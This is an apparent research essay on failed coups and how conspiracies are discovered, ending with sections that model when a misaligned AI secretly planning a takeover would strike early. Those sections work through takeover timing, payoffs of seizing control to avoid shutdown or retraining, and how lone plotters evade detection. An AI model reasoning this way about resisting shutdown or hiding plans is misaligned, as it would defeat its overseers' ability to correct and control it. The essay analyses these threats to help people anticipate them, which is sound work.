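His method also harmed people who had no part in any plot. Timoneda and colleagues write that he relied increasingly on torture and killings without trial, and that rulers with this much personal power tend to become more brutal and erratic. Even a very effective response to a failed coup can leave the country worse off.

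### Does a failed coup change a country's direction?

Powell and colleagues think a failed coup mostly reinforces what the government was already doing. This partly corrects Powell's earlier work with Thyne. In 2016, the two reported that an authoritarian country's chance of becoming a democracy roughly doubled in the three years after a failed coup, although it stayed low. They suggested that a frightened ruler might offer reforms to save himself.

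The data behind that finding included only 13 such transitions, which Powell and colleagues re-examined, studying the African cases in detail. In six, a successful coup had also taken place recently. In another five, the country had lost its leader in some other way, such as an assassination or mass protests. The remaining two were Madagascar and Zambia. Madagascar's president had already scheduled elections before the coup attempt in July 1992, and its plotters were followers of a radical preacher and had no clear connection to the army.

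In Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda agreed to a referendum on one-party rule just before the failed coup of June 30, 1990. After the coup attempt, he dropped the referendum and allowed a multiparty election, which he lost. Powell and colleagues accept that the coup attempt may have influenced him, though he was also facing large protests.

Their main example of the opposite outcome is Kenya. President Daniel arap Moi made the country a one-party state by law in June 1982. On August 1, junior members of the air force took over the radio station, the airport and the central bank, but loyal troops defeated them within a day. Moi replaced the heads of the air force and the police, whose circle he suspected of knowing about the plot and doing nothing. He also detained opposition leaders. Over the next year, his allies hinted that Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister, was a traitor, and Moi drove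 him out of politics and called an early election to remove Njonjo's supporters from parliament.

Governments moving towards democracy can use a failed coup in much the same way. In September 2015 a faction of Burkina Faso's presidential guard arrested the interim president a month before planned elections. The coup collapsed within a week, parliament dissolved the guard, and the country voted in November.

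Powell and colleagues argue carefully, but from a small number of cases and without an effect size. They had good reason to examine each transition, since this let them see whether the reforms or the coup came first. But they chose Kenya as an illustration and could have chosen other countries. A ruler's direction is also easier to see in hindsight. In 1974 Gaddafi seemed to be moving towards shared rule, and the failed coup reversed this. In Timoneda and colleagues' data, dictators' personalism scores were also, on average, flat or falling slightly before the failed coup and rose sharply after it. For dictatorships, then, the evidence favours the view that failed coups changed the ruler's course. Powell and colleagues are more convincing about governments that had already begun to open up, which most of Timoneda and colleagues' data would not cover.

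### Purges and survival

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, scored how harshly governments punished people after failed coups and compared this with how long the leaders stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who carried out more severe purges lasted longer. Purges did not prolong democratic leaders' time in office, and changes in military spending did not help either group stay longer. The paper's summary of the results gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

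A dictator needs a good deal of strength to execute or dismiss dozens of officers, and a strong dictator would probably have lasted longer anyway, so it would be hasty to conclude that purges keep dictators in power. In Turkey, for example, it is hard to separate the effect of the purge from that of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's existing strength. The July 2016 coup attempt left 251 people dead and more than 2,200 injured, according to *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders*, an article in War on the Rocks, a website on security affairs. Erdoğan called the attempt a gift from God, and Powell and colleagues report that within days the authorities had rounded up thousands of soldiers, judges and political opponents. He was still in power seven years later, but he had been winning elections for more than a decade before the attempt, and many soldiers and civilians had opposed it.

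Purges may also explain part of the coup trap. A government purging its army after a failed coup may announce invented plots, and each would appear in Collier and Hoeffler's data as a new event soon after the last. The risk of another real plot may therefore start lower, or fall faster, than their figures suggest.

### What a failure reveals

A failed coup gives information to both the ruler and his potential rivals, though the ruler's advantage is more obvious. Before a coup, he can't easily tell a loyal general from one who is pretending, because both praise him in public. The attempt forces people to choose a side, and afterwards he knows who moved troops against him, who defended him and who waited at home for news.

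He also gains a pretext for dismissals that would otherwise risk provoking a coup. In Algeria on December 10, 1967, President Houari Boumédiène removed or reassigned five members of the ruling council, most of them allies of the army commander, Colonel Tahar Zbiri. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital. After the coup failed, Boumédiène could abolish the general staff and take personal command of the armed forces without much resistance. Zbiri went into hiding, organised assassination attempts and fled to Tunisia the next summer.

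The remaining insiders have a reason to go along with all this. They have just seen that a rival faction might take over and throw them out, so a more powerful dictator may look like the better option. They would also find it harder to organise against him. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a failed coup temporarily weakens the ability of a dictator's allies to coordinate, and found support for this in data on military purges by 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003.

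But outsiders and undetected plotters also learn that people close to the ruler thought he could be beaten, and they may see how close the coup came to succeeding. In Sierra Leone in March 1971, President Siaka Stevens went into hiding while Brigadier John Bangura announced a coup on the radio. The army split, and the coup collapsed only after the army's third-ranking officer publicly denounced it and other officers arrested Bangura. Stevens now knew whom to trust, and he gave command of the army to Joseph Momoh, who had passed him intelligence. But everyone else could see that he had nearly lost. Within a week he was bringing in soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to protect him, and he paid his own troops to accept disarmament. If another group of officers had been ready in those few days, they might have had a good chance of overthrowing him.

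Which effect is stronger depends partly on why the coup failed. If most of the army fought for the ruler, the failure should discourage anyone considering a second attempt. But Easton and Siverson point out, in a passage that Timoneda and colleagues quote, that coups often fail through incompetence, poor planning or bad luck, and that such failures reveal little about the strength of either side. A competent officer who sees a coup fail through incompetence might reasonably decide that the same plan could still work.

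The ruler's advantage also depends on finding the right people. Timoneda and colleagues accept that some conspirators escape notice, but argue that they will have to lie low for a while and that captured co-conspirators may name them under torture. In Turkey after 1957, the hidden plotters lay low and then became active again. The ruler also needs to act quickly for the same reason. Timoneda and colleagues describe the period after a failed coup as a temporary window, and most of the rise in personalism comes in the first two years.

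### The missing number

None of these studies gives the share of failed plotters who later take power, and nobody seems to have tracked the leaders of failed coups to find out.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 military coups and coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 229 succeeded and 248 failed. It identifies their leaders, mainly to compare insiders at the top of the regime with officers outside the political elite, and finds that the insiders succeeded much more often. The list could be a starting point for studying what happens after a failed coup, but the data are designed to show what happened to rulers after successful coups, not what happened to the plotters after failed ones.

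A few well-known cases give a lower limit for the share of failed coups whose leaders later came to power. Chávez and Rawlings both took power after failed coups. Lieutenant Colonel Ollanta Humala led the revolt in Peru in late October 2000 that Powell and colleagues' table of transitions lists as a failed coup, and Peruvians elected him president in 2011. In the Central African Republic, Ange-Félix Patassé and General François Bozizé were both behind a failed coup in 1982. Patassé won the presidency in 1993, and Bozizé overthrew him in 2003. These four cases would be 1.6% of the 248 failed coups. The true share must be higher unless these are the only such cases, but we can't tell from these studies whether it is closer to 3% or 15%.

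Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. Stevens had Bangura executed three months after the coup in Sierra Leone, so Bangura would count as a failed plotter who never returned, though we can't know what he would have done if he had lived. A low share of returning plotters might mean that failed plotters are rarely dangerous, or that governments kill or imprison most of the dangerous ones. The count would also miss cases in which somebody else later seizes power. Only a count by country would include those.

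## How conspiracies are discovered

The chance that somebody discovers a plot before it reaches open action depends heavily on how many people share the secret.

### Machiavelli on accomplices

The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli devoted a long chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, from around 1517, to conspiracies. In 1513 the authorities in Florence had arrested and tortured him because his name was on a list belonging to plotters against the Medici family, though he probably had no part in the plot.

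The chapter, available in English as Standard Ebooks' *Of Conspiracies*, covers the dangers before, during and after the act. During the act, plotters lose their nerve or have to change the plan at the last moment. The Pazzi conspirators of 1478 meant to kill Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici at a banquet. When they learned that Giuliano would not attend, they moved the attack to Florence's cathedral. One of the chosen killers refused to commit murder in a church, his replacements did the job badly, and Lorenzo survived. After the act, the victim's relatives may take revenge, or the public may have loved him, as Julius Caesar's killers discovered.

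Machiavelli thought conspirators faced the most danger before they acted. He wrote that plots are discovered through disclosure or conjecture. Disclosure can be deliberate. A plotter can safely confide only in people who would die for him, and he will know at most one or two. Otherwise he has to recruit people with a grudge against the ruler, and telling such a man about the plot gives him a chance to profit by betraying it. Disclosure can also be careless, as when a servant overhears a conversation.

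Conjecture means somebody works out the plot from the preparations. On the day before the planned murder of the emperor Nero, the conspirator Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves, and told his freedman Milichus to sharpen an old dagger and prepare bandages. Milichus guessed the plot and reported him. Guards arrested Scaevinus and a friend, Natalis, who had talked with him in private the day before. The two men gave different accounts of that conversation, and the whole conspiracy came out under torture.

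Each added confidant raises the risk in more than one way. He might talk or be overheard, and if the police catch him with another conspirator, their stories have to match. Machiavelli thought discovery was certain once more than three or four people knew. He exaggerated, since by his own account more than fifty people knew about the Pazzi plot and it stayed secret until the day of the attack, though he regarded such cases as miracles.

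Machiavelli advised plotters to tell their accomplices only when it was time to act, so that nobody had time to inform. When some Persian nobles asked for time to think about killing a usurper, Darius said that they must act at once or he would denounce them all. If a plotter had to confide in somebody earlier, Machiavelli advised choosing one person and putting nothing in writing, so that any accusation would be one man's word against another's.

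### The letter to Lord Monteagle

The Gunpowder Plot shows how a late recruit can expose a well-kept secret. Robert Catesby and other English Catholics planned to blow up the House of Lords at the State Opening of Parliament on November 5, 1605. The explosion would have killed King James I, members of his family, his chief ministers and the members of Parliament present, according to The National Archives' *How the Gunpowder Treason was discovered*.

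Catesby's group grew from five in May 1604 to 13 by October 1605. On October 26 a Catholic nobleman, Lord Monteagle, received an unsigned letter advising him to stay away from Parliament, which would suffer "a terrible blow". He took it straight to Robert Cecil, the king's chief minister. According to UK Parliament's *Discovery and flight*, the government already had some inkling of a plot, but the letter was its first clear intelligence.

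Nobody knows for certain who wrote the letter to Monteagle. The catalogue entry for Folger Shakespeare Library's *Copy of letter from Francis Tresham[?] to William Parker, Lord Monteagle* gives Tresham, a conspirator and Monteagle's brother-in-law, as the probable author. Famous Trials' *Anonymous Letter Sent on October 26, 1605 to Lord Monteagle* favors the explanation that Monteagle asked someone to write it to clear himself of suspicion. But it adds that he might have learned of the plot from Tresham, so the leak may have begun with Tresham in both accounts.

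Tresham had joined the plot only about 12 days before the letter arrived. Catesby was running short of money, so he had recruited him and two other wealthy men that autumn. Plague had delayed the opening of Parliament twice. If it had opened in February as first planned, Tresham would probably never have heard of the gunpowder.

Cecil made no visible move for nine days. Machiavelli had advised rulers to pretend ignorance of a plot until they were ready to crush it, because plotters who know they have been found out have nothing to lose. Catesby's group did hear about the letter, but decided to carry on. Searchers caught Guy Fawkes with the gunpowder on the night of November 4. His confession, quoted in Knipe's *Conspiracy and Conscience*, includes the line "The giving Warning to One overthrew us All."

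### A formula for leaks

Machiavelli's argument about numbers is easy to put into mathematical form. Suppose that each member of a conspiracy leaks at a hazard rate of λ (lambda) per year, and that members leak independently of one another. The chance that one member keeps quiet for t years is exp(−λt), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance that all N members keep quiet is that figure multiplied by itself N times, or exp(−λNt). The chance of exposure by time t is therefore

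1 − exp(−λNt)

With λ = 0.05 a year, which means that each member has about a 5% chance of leaking in any year, the formula gives these results:

| People in the plot | One month | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 2% | 22% | 39% |
| 20 | 8% | 63% | 86% |
| 50 | 19% | 92% | 99% |

Nobody has measured λ for coup plots, so the value used here is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any value. Twenty people who would each almost certainly keep a secret for a year will probably fail to keep it as a group.

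The number of people and the time they keep the secret affect the risk only through their product, measured in person-years. This is why Machiavelli's remedy of telling others only at the last moment works. A leader who plans alone for a year and tells 19 others the day before accumulates only about 1.05 person-years, so his risk is still about 5%, instead of the 63% it would be if all 20 had known for the whole year. Castro did something similar at Moncada by hiding the target from most of his men until the last hours.

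The Gunpowder Plot also shows a flaw in the formula. Based on the usual dates for when each man joined, the 13 conspirators had kept the secret for a total of about 11 person-years when Monteagle received the letter. The three wealthy latecomers accounted for only about 1% of this, yet one of them probably leaked it. A plot's founders tend to be its most committed members, and they bring in later recruits for their money or soldiers. A more realistic formula would give recruits a higher λ than founders, so total risk would rise faster than the number of members.

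Leaks are not independent either. If a conspirator hears that a colleague is wavering, he has a reason to confess before the colleague does.

### Grimes's estimate

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016, PLOS ONE) is the best-known attempt to measure a leak rate. Grimes wanted to test whether a huge alleged conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. For small groups, his formula gives almost the same answers as the one above.

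He estimated the rate from three exposed secrets: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate that would make it so.

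| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes then used the lowest rate, which is the most favorable to the alleged conspirators. Even so, at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. A moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

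Three days after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out a mistake. For conspiracies whose members die off, Grimes's graphs showed the chance that the secret had already come out falling over time. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, fixed the equations. The main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

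The data are a more serious problem. Another commenter in the same thread noted that one of the three rates is more than 50 times the other two, which makes any general figure doubtful. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects more broadly that all three secrets came out, so they provide no evidence about secrets that people kept. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted an institution's whole staff, when only a fraction of them could have known. Leaving out well-kept secrets makes the leak rate too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low. Grimes acknowledged both problems, and thought his high head counts more than made up for the bias from his choice of cases.

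Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described the NSA's access to his company's network in 2006, and two NSA employees had come forward before Snowden, but none of them had Snowden's proof. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial condemning the Tuskegee study to two national newspapers, and nothing happened. This objection is sound and well supported by these examples, although Hagen wants to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories on principle, and some of the theories he treats gently, such as those about vaccines, have much weaker support than his criticisms of Grimes.

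### Why these rates do not fit coup plots

Grimes's rates give implausibly low chances of exposure for coup plots. If 20 officers plot for a year, his lowest rate implies about a 1 in 12,000 chance of exposure, and his highest about 1 in 200. Yet about a quarter of the events on the Cline Center's list are foiled plots.

Part of the difference comes from whom Grimes counted. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew enough about PRISM to expose it, the true rate of exposure per person was about 100 times higher than his figure. In a coup plot, nearly everyone he would count knows that something illegal is happening.

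Leakers and coup plotters who change their minds also have to convince different audiences. The people with the authority to stop PRISM were running it, so a leaker had to reach the public with enough evidence to overcome official denials. A coup plotter only has to convince one security officer, whose job is to listen to such reports.

Coup informers also have stronger incentives to come forward than a whistleblower like Snowden, who gave up his career and his country. An officer who betrays a coup plot may be promoted, and he may be hanged if he stays silent and the plot fails. A government can weaken these incentives by punishing informers, as Turkey did with Major Kuşçu.

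Coup plotters also have to approach people who may say no, while an institution hiding its own misconduct seldom has to ask outsiders to join. Louis-Napoleon's failed approach to General Voirol, for example, alerted a loyal officer months before the Strasbourg rising.

All of this makes a coup plot leak faster, but plotters need secrecy for much less time. A coup becomes public when the tanks move, so exposure an hour later does not matter. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's similar argument that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy to succeed.

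### Foiled terrorist plots

Terrorist plots are closer to coup plots in size and purpose, and researchers have better records of how police discovered them. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010 that failed or never went ahead. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Another 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and Dahl could not establish a cause for the remaining 24.

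Of the 128, 89 were domestic plots, and 66 of those failed at least partly because of informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications helped stop only 11, and interrogations of detainees helped stop seven. Dahl concluded that most plots fail because somebody tells the police exactly what the plotters are doing, not because an analyst connects scattered clues.

In January 2006, a group of men took a video to an electronics shop to have it copied to a DVD. An employee saw that it showed the men firing what looked like automatic weapons, and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group, recorded the men discussing an attack on the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, and arrested them 15 months later when two of them tried to buy machine guns.

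Dahl's list contains only failed plots, so it can't show what share of plots the authorities stop. He acknowledged that successful plots may also have had informants. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a later project he worked on with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson, includes successful plots. It covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017, of which intervention wholly or partly foiled 82%. The main cause was surveillance in 36% of foiled plots, an informant in 29%, and a tip from the community or family in 17%. Of the 114 plots with enough information, the authorities discovered 61 when the plotters had only expressed their intentions.

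We should not expect governments to stop 82% of coup plots. Officers already have weapons and a reason to meet, while a would-be bomber often has to ask strangers for explosives and risks asking someone who works for the FBI. The 82% also includes stings in which undercover agents supplied a fake bomb and waited for the suspect to use it. Some of those suspects would probably never have managed an attack on their own.

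START classed only 14% of the plots as the work of true lone wolves, who had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with anyone they took for a supporter. About 63% of plots by confirmed or possible lone wolves had at least some success, compared with about 21% of all plots.

Yet two-thirds of the plots involved only one attacker, so most people who planned to attack alone were not lone wolves in this sense. Hosam Smadi, who tried to blow up a Dallas skyscraper in 2009, was the only attacker in his plot, but he was exposed because he was still looking for people to talk to. The FBI noticed him praising terrorism online, and undercover agents posed as fellow militants and gave him a fake bomb.

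The 63% figure comes from only about 20 cases, and lone attackers may choose simpler methods, which are harder to stop. The figure is also probably too high, because a lone plotter who loses interest leaves no record, while an informant may still expose a group that does.

### Rebel groups that vanished early

The political scientist Janet Lewis argues in *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?* (2017) that the record of how conflicts begin systematically omits rebels who fail before committing substantial violence. Rebel groups tend to form secretly in remote areas, so her work on Uganda set out to include every group that formed there in the period she studied, however briefly it lasted.

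*Kinship and insurgency* (Merriman 2020), a report of a talk by Lewis, describes 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda since 1986. Four became viable, meaning they posed at least a minimal threat to the central government's authority, and 12 failed. Lewis later compiled a list of 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. According to a review of her book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, only 32% of them appear in the widely used armed conflict dataset that PRIO produces with Uppsala University. Someone who relied on that dataset would not know about the other two-thirds.

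Even Lewis's count may be too low. *The Fates of African Rebels* describes an investigation of newspaper articles that found almost 50 armed groups in Uganda between 1986 and 2002. The higher count probably comes mostly from a looser definition of a group. But if there were 50 and only Lewis's four became viable, the viable share would be 8% instead of 25%.

Secrecy works differently for these rebels than for plotters in a capital, because villagers who have not joined them can see armed men in the forest. The book review *Janet I. Lewis. How Insurgency Begins* explains that new groups depend on local civilians to keep their secret, and that they often dissolve for lack of support or are crushed by security forces while they are weak.

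The leak formula should therefore count everyone who knows, not just members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 rebels each leak at a rate of 0.05 a year and 300 villagers who know about them each leak at 0.01. The villagers contribute 3.0 to the yearly rate and the rebels 0.75, so the chance of exposure within three months is about 61%, compared with about 17% if only the rebels knew. Lewis (2020) argues in *A Theory of Rebel Group Formation* that new rebels use small early attacks and rumours to influence what civilians think of them, hoping that the civilians will keep quiet. Some of these attacks are thus part of an effort to stay hidden from the government, though they must also attract its attention.

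Many of these groups were known at least to the security forces that crushed them. But a local army commander can end a rebellion of 30 men without anyone in the capital or abroad learning about it. An early failure can therefore serve as a warning to only a few officials.

### Discovery without accomplices

A plotter who works alone cannot be betrayed by an accomplice, reported by someone he tried to recruit, or contradicted by a fellow prisoner. Infiltration and wiretaps also mostly require him to talk to someone. Machiavelli thought that a lone plotter ran no risk before he acted.

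This goes too far, because preparations can still give a lone plotter away. Scaevinus's will and bandages would have looked just as suspicious if he had been planning to kill Nero by himself. Dahl gives several modern examples. In December 1999 a customs officer became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam as he entered the United States to carry out a bombing. In 1995 a fire in a Manila apartment led police to a plot to blow up a dozen airliners. James Kenneth Gluck sent judges a letter threatening biological warfare, and police found materials for making the poison ricin in his home.

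Such discoveries are less common than betrayals. Chance encounters, unrelated police work and the plotters' own threats contributed to at most 19 of Dahl's 89 domestic cases. Some of the public tips must also have come from strangers who noticed something odd, as the shop employee did, but Dahl does not count those separately.

We can add these routes to the formula as a second rate, μ (mu), at which outsiders discover a plot without help from anyone in it:

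1 − exp(−(λN + μ)t)

If μ is 0.1 a year and λ is still 0.05, the chance of exposure within a year rises from 63% to 67% for a group of 20, and from 5% to 14% for one person. Better searches and inspections therefore add little protection against a large group, which will probably betray itself anyway. But they provide most of the protection against a lone plotter, and would do the same against an AI that needed no accomplices.

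Neither rate helps much when the plotter's preparations are legal. Machiavelli observed that in a republic an ambitious citizen can gather power openly without revealing what he wants it for. Pandolfo Petrucci returned to Siena from exile and took command of the public guard, a routine post that other men had turned down. Everybody knew about the appointment, so an informer who reported it would have revealed nothing new. Petrucci later used the guard to make himself ruler of the city.

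## Models of when a plotter strikes too early

Plots also come to light without an informer when plotters act before they are ready. They might do so because they overrate their chances, or because they judge their chances correctly but expect to lose them by waiting. Hitler similarly brought his putsch forward in 1923 because he thought his rivals were about to act.

Both reasons are simple enough to model. The numbers in these models are invented, so we can use the results to see which assumptions matter, but not to predict when an AI would attempt anything.

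### The most optimistic plotter moves first

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) simulated the effect of overconfidence. The title comes from a video-game clip in which a player charges into a fight while his teammates are still planning.

The simulation has 1,000 AI systems that secretly plan to take over the world. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, say 80%, but must estimate how long it needs. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years. Each system attacks once it has prepared for the time it estimated.

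Most of these systems would be roughly ready when they attacked. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, and over many runs the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years and never close to ten.

We can get the same result without a simulation. If F(t) is the chance that one system's estimate is below t years, the chance that none of n systems has attacked by then is

(1 − F(t))^n

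One system has only about a 1 in 740 chance of an estimate below four years. With 1,000 systems, the chance that at least one of them has attacked by year four is about 74%. Adding up the chance of no attack over all values of t gives the expected date of the first one, which works out as

10 − 2 × m(n)

Here m(n) is how far the most extreme of n draws from a bell curve lies from the average, in standard deviations. It is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws, 1.54 for ten and 0.85 for three. The expected first attack therefore comes at about 3.5 years with 1,000 plotters, 6.9 years with ten and 8.3 years with three. (The 3.5 is an average and the 3.8 is the most common value. They differ because a few runs contain an extremely low estimate.)

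With ten plotters, titotal found that the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years and was almost never on time. With three, he thought the first attack was about as likely to be on time as to be at least four years early. The formula is slightly more favorable to the three plotters. It gives a 12.5% chance that all three estimates are at least ten years and about a 7% chance that the lowest is under six.

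The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the problem also affects people with good intentions. If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good, somebody will take it more often than is best.

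A plotter could correct for this by waiting longer, as a careful bidder does by bidding less. A plotter who knew that it had 999 rivals with independent estimates could add about 6.5 years to its own estimate. If all 1,000 did this, the first attack would on average come on time. But hidden plotters don't know how many others there are, and finding out would require contact, which increases the risk of exposure.

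The simulation gives the timing of the first attack but not its outcome. Suppose the chance of winning rises quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 80% after ten years. A system that attacks after 3.5 years would have a 43% chance. If the chance instead stays near zero until about the ninth year, the same attack would almost certainly fail. titotal points out that a system that is bad at estimating may also be bad at fighting. That makes failure more likely than the timing alone suggests.

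### Successive releases

AI companies release systems one after another, and later ones are usually more capable. In a second simulation, titotal spread the releases over five years. The preparation time a system actually needed fell from ten years for the first release to one year for the last, and the standard deviation of the estimates of that time fell from three years to one.

Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. An early system that is three standard deviations too optimistic estimates that it needs one year instead of ten, so it attacks in year one, long before the best systems exist.

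A slower version gave the opposite result. The releases took 50 years, the preparation time needed fell from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of the systems' estimates fell from ten years to 0.1. An early system whose estimate is three standard deviations too optimistic plans to attack in year 70. The last system appears in year 50, needs one year and estimates this almost perfectly, so it attacks first, in about year 51, and is ready. When titotal cut the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again, because the overoptimistic early system attacked in about year 40.

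The hopeful result therefore depends on early systems making their mistakes before later systems become competent. If takeover is extremely hard for early systems and capabilities then improve quickly, even the foolish ones may still be preparing when a competent one arrives. He considers this possible but unlikely, and adds that it would give people more time to discover the plots.

### Shared errors

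Both simulations assume that each system errs independently, which is a strong assumption for AI. A thousand copies of one model, given the same information, would probably make nearly the same estimate, so they might count as one plotter. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same text and by similar methods.

To include this, we can split each estimate's error into a part that all the systems share and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two estimates is ρ (rho), the expected first attack comes at

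10 − 2 × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

The shared part moves all the estimates up or down together, so only the individual part can make one plotter much more optimistic than the rest.

| Correlation | 1,000 plotters | 10 plotters | 3 plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 7.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.75 | 6.8 years | 8.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.95 | 8.6 years | 9.3 years | 9.6 years |

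If the plotters' errors have a correlation of 0.75, a thousand plotters give about as much advance notice as ten with independent errors. There is also roughly a 3% chance that the shared error makes them so pessimistic that even the first attack comes on time, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent.

Nobody knows the right correlation. It would be low if, as titotal expects, there are thousands of very different systems trained under very different conditions, and higher if a few companies supply nearly all the capable models.

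### Do language models overrate themselves?

Shared errors can also make every plotter too optimistic. In the simulations, the estimates are right on average, but today's language models tend to err in one direction.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where the more capable models seemed to be getting better at this and were also less overconfident.

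In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A job paid a dollar if the model succeeded and cost it a dollar if it failed, and the researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures, and by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the jobs and making money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

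The models' decisions were close to rational, given the success rates they expected. But those expectations were too high, so the models accepted jobs they should have turned down. The plotter in the simulations similarly follows a sensible rule and errs only in its estimate. A plotter would have fewer opportunities to learn, though, because it may not get another attempt after a failed takeover.

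The difficulty of a takeover could make the error worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Seizing a country is extremely hard, but results from reasoning tests are weak evidence of how a model would judge its chances of doing it.

Barkan and colleagues also relied on the models' self-reported confidence, and turned off the models' hidden reasoning in both of these experiments. In a third experiment, with longer programming tasks, models that could reason were no better calibrated than the others. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly, so these results are better evidence about today's weak systems than about systems that could threaten a government.

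### Fear of losing the chance

A plotter who estimates everything correctly may still move early if waiting is dangerous. If a misaligned AI waits, its developers might discover its aims, or they might replace it with a newer model without suspecting it. Another AI with different aims might also take over first.

Further training could also change its goals. If an AI performs well in training only to hide what it wants, its real goals make little difference to its performance. Training then puts little pressure on those goals to change but does nothing to preserve them, so they could drift as a side effect of other changes. If the AI cares only about its present goals, a later version with different goals is of no use to it.

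If these dangers are serious, the first real attempt might come from a system that is barely capable of one, perhaps superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at many others. People would have a much better chance against that system than against the one Bostrom described.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts part of this argument into mathematics. An AI earns one unit of reward in each period while it runs, and people shut it down with probability q in each period. It values a reward one period later at γ (gamma) times its present value, so a γ near 1 means that it is patient. If it cooperates forever, its expected reward is

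1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

If it takes control at a cost of C, nobody can shut it down again and its reward is

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus its cost. The AI therefore gains by taking over if the cost is below about 49 periods' reward. For a less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the cost would have to be below about 3.7.

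This shows how even a small risk of shutdown can matter to a patient AI. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI loses the same amount from it whenever it acts, so the AI should act immediately or never. He notes that the analysis becomes more complex if waiting improves the AI's chances of success, which is the only case in which an attempt can be premature.

### How long to wait

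A small model, again only an illustration, includes the benefit of waiting. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after t years of preparation, and let h be the hazard rate at which somebody stops or replaces the plotter. The chance that it is still in place after t years is exp(−ht), so it should choose the t that maximises

p(t) · exp(−ht)

Suppose p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/5). The chance of success is then 18% after one year, 63% after five and 86% after ten. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to strike:

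t = 5 × ln(1 + 1/(5h))

The chance of success at that moment is 1/(1 + 5h). The last three columns of the table show how the plot ends if the plotter follows this rule.

| Hazard rate h, per year | Best time to strike | Chance of success at that time | Stopped or replaced first | Strikes and fails | Strikes and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.0 years | 91% | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 years | 67% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
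| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 29% | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 2 | About 6 months | 9% | 61% | 35% | 4% |

At h = 0.5, the plotter's attempts fail 71% of the time even though it makes no mistakes, so a better forecaster would act the same way. Premature attempts caused by overconfidence should become rarer as judgement improves, but those caused by fear will continue as long as waiting is dangerous.

In this model, a plotter in more danger fails visibly more often and takes over less often. Companies that replace their models every few months may therefore get some unplanned protection. Many of the outcomes in the "stopped or replaced" column would warn nobody, though, because an ordinary retirement can end a plot without anyone learning about it.

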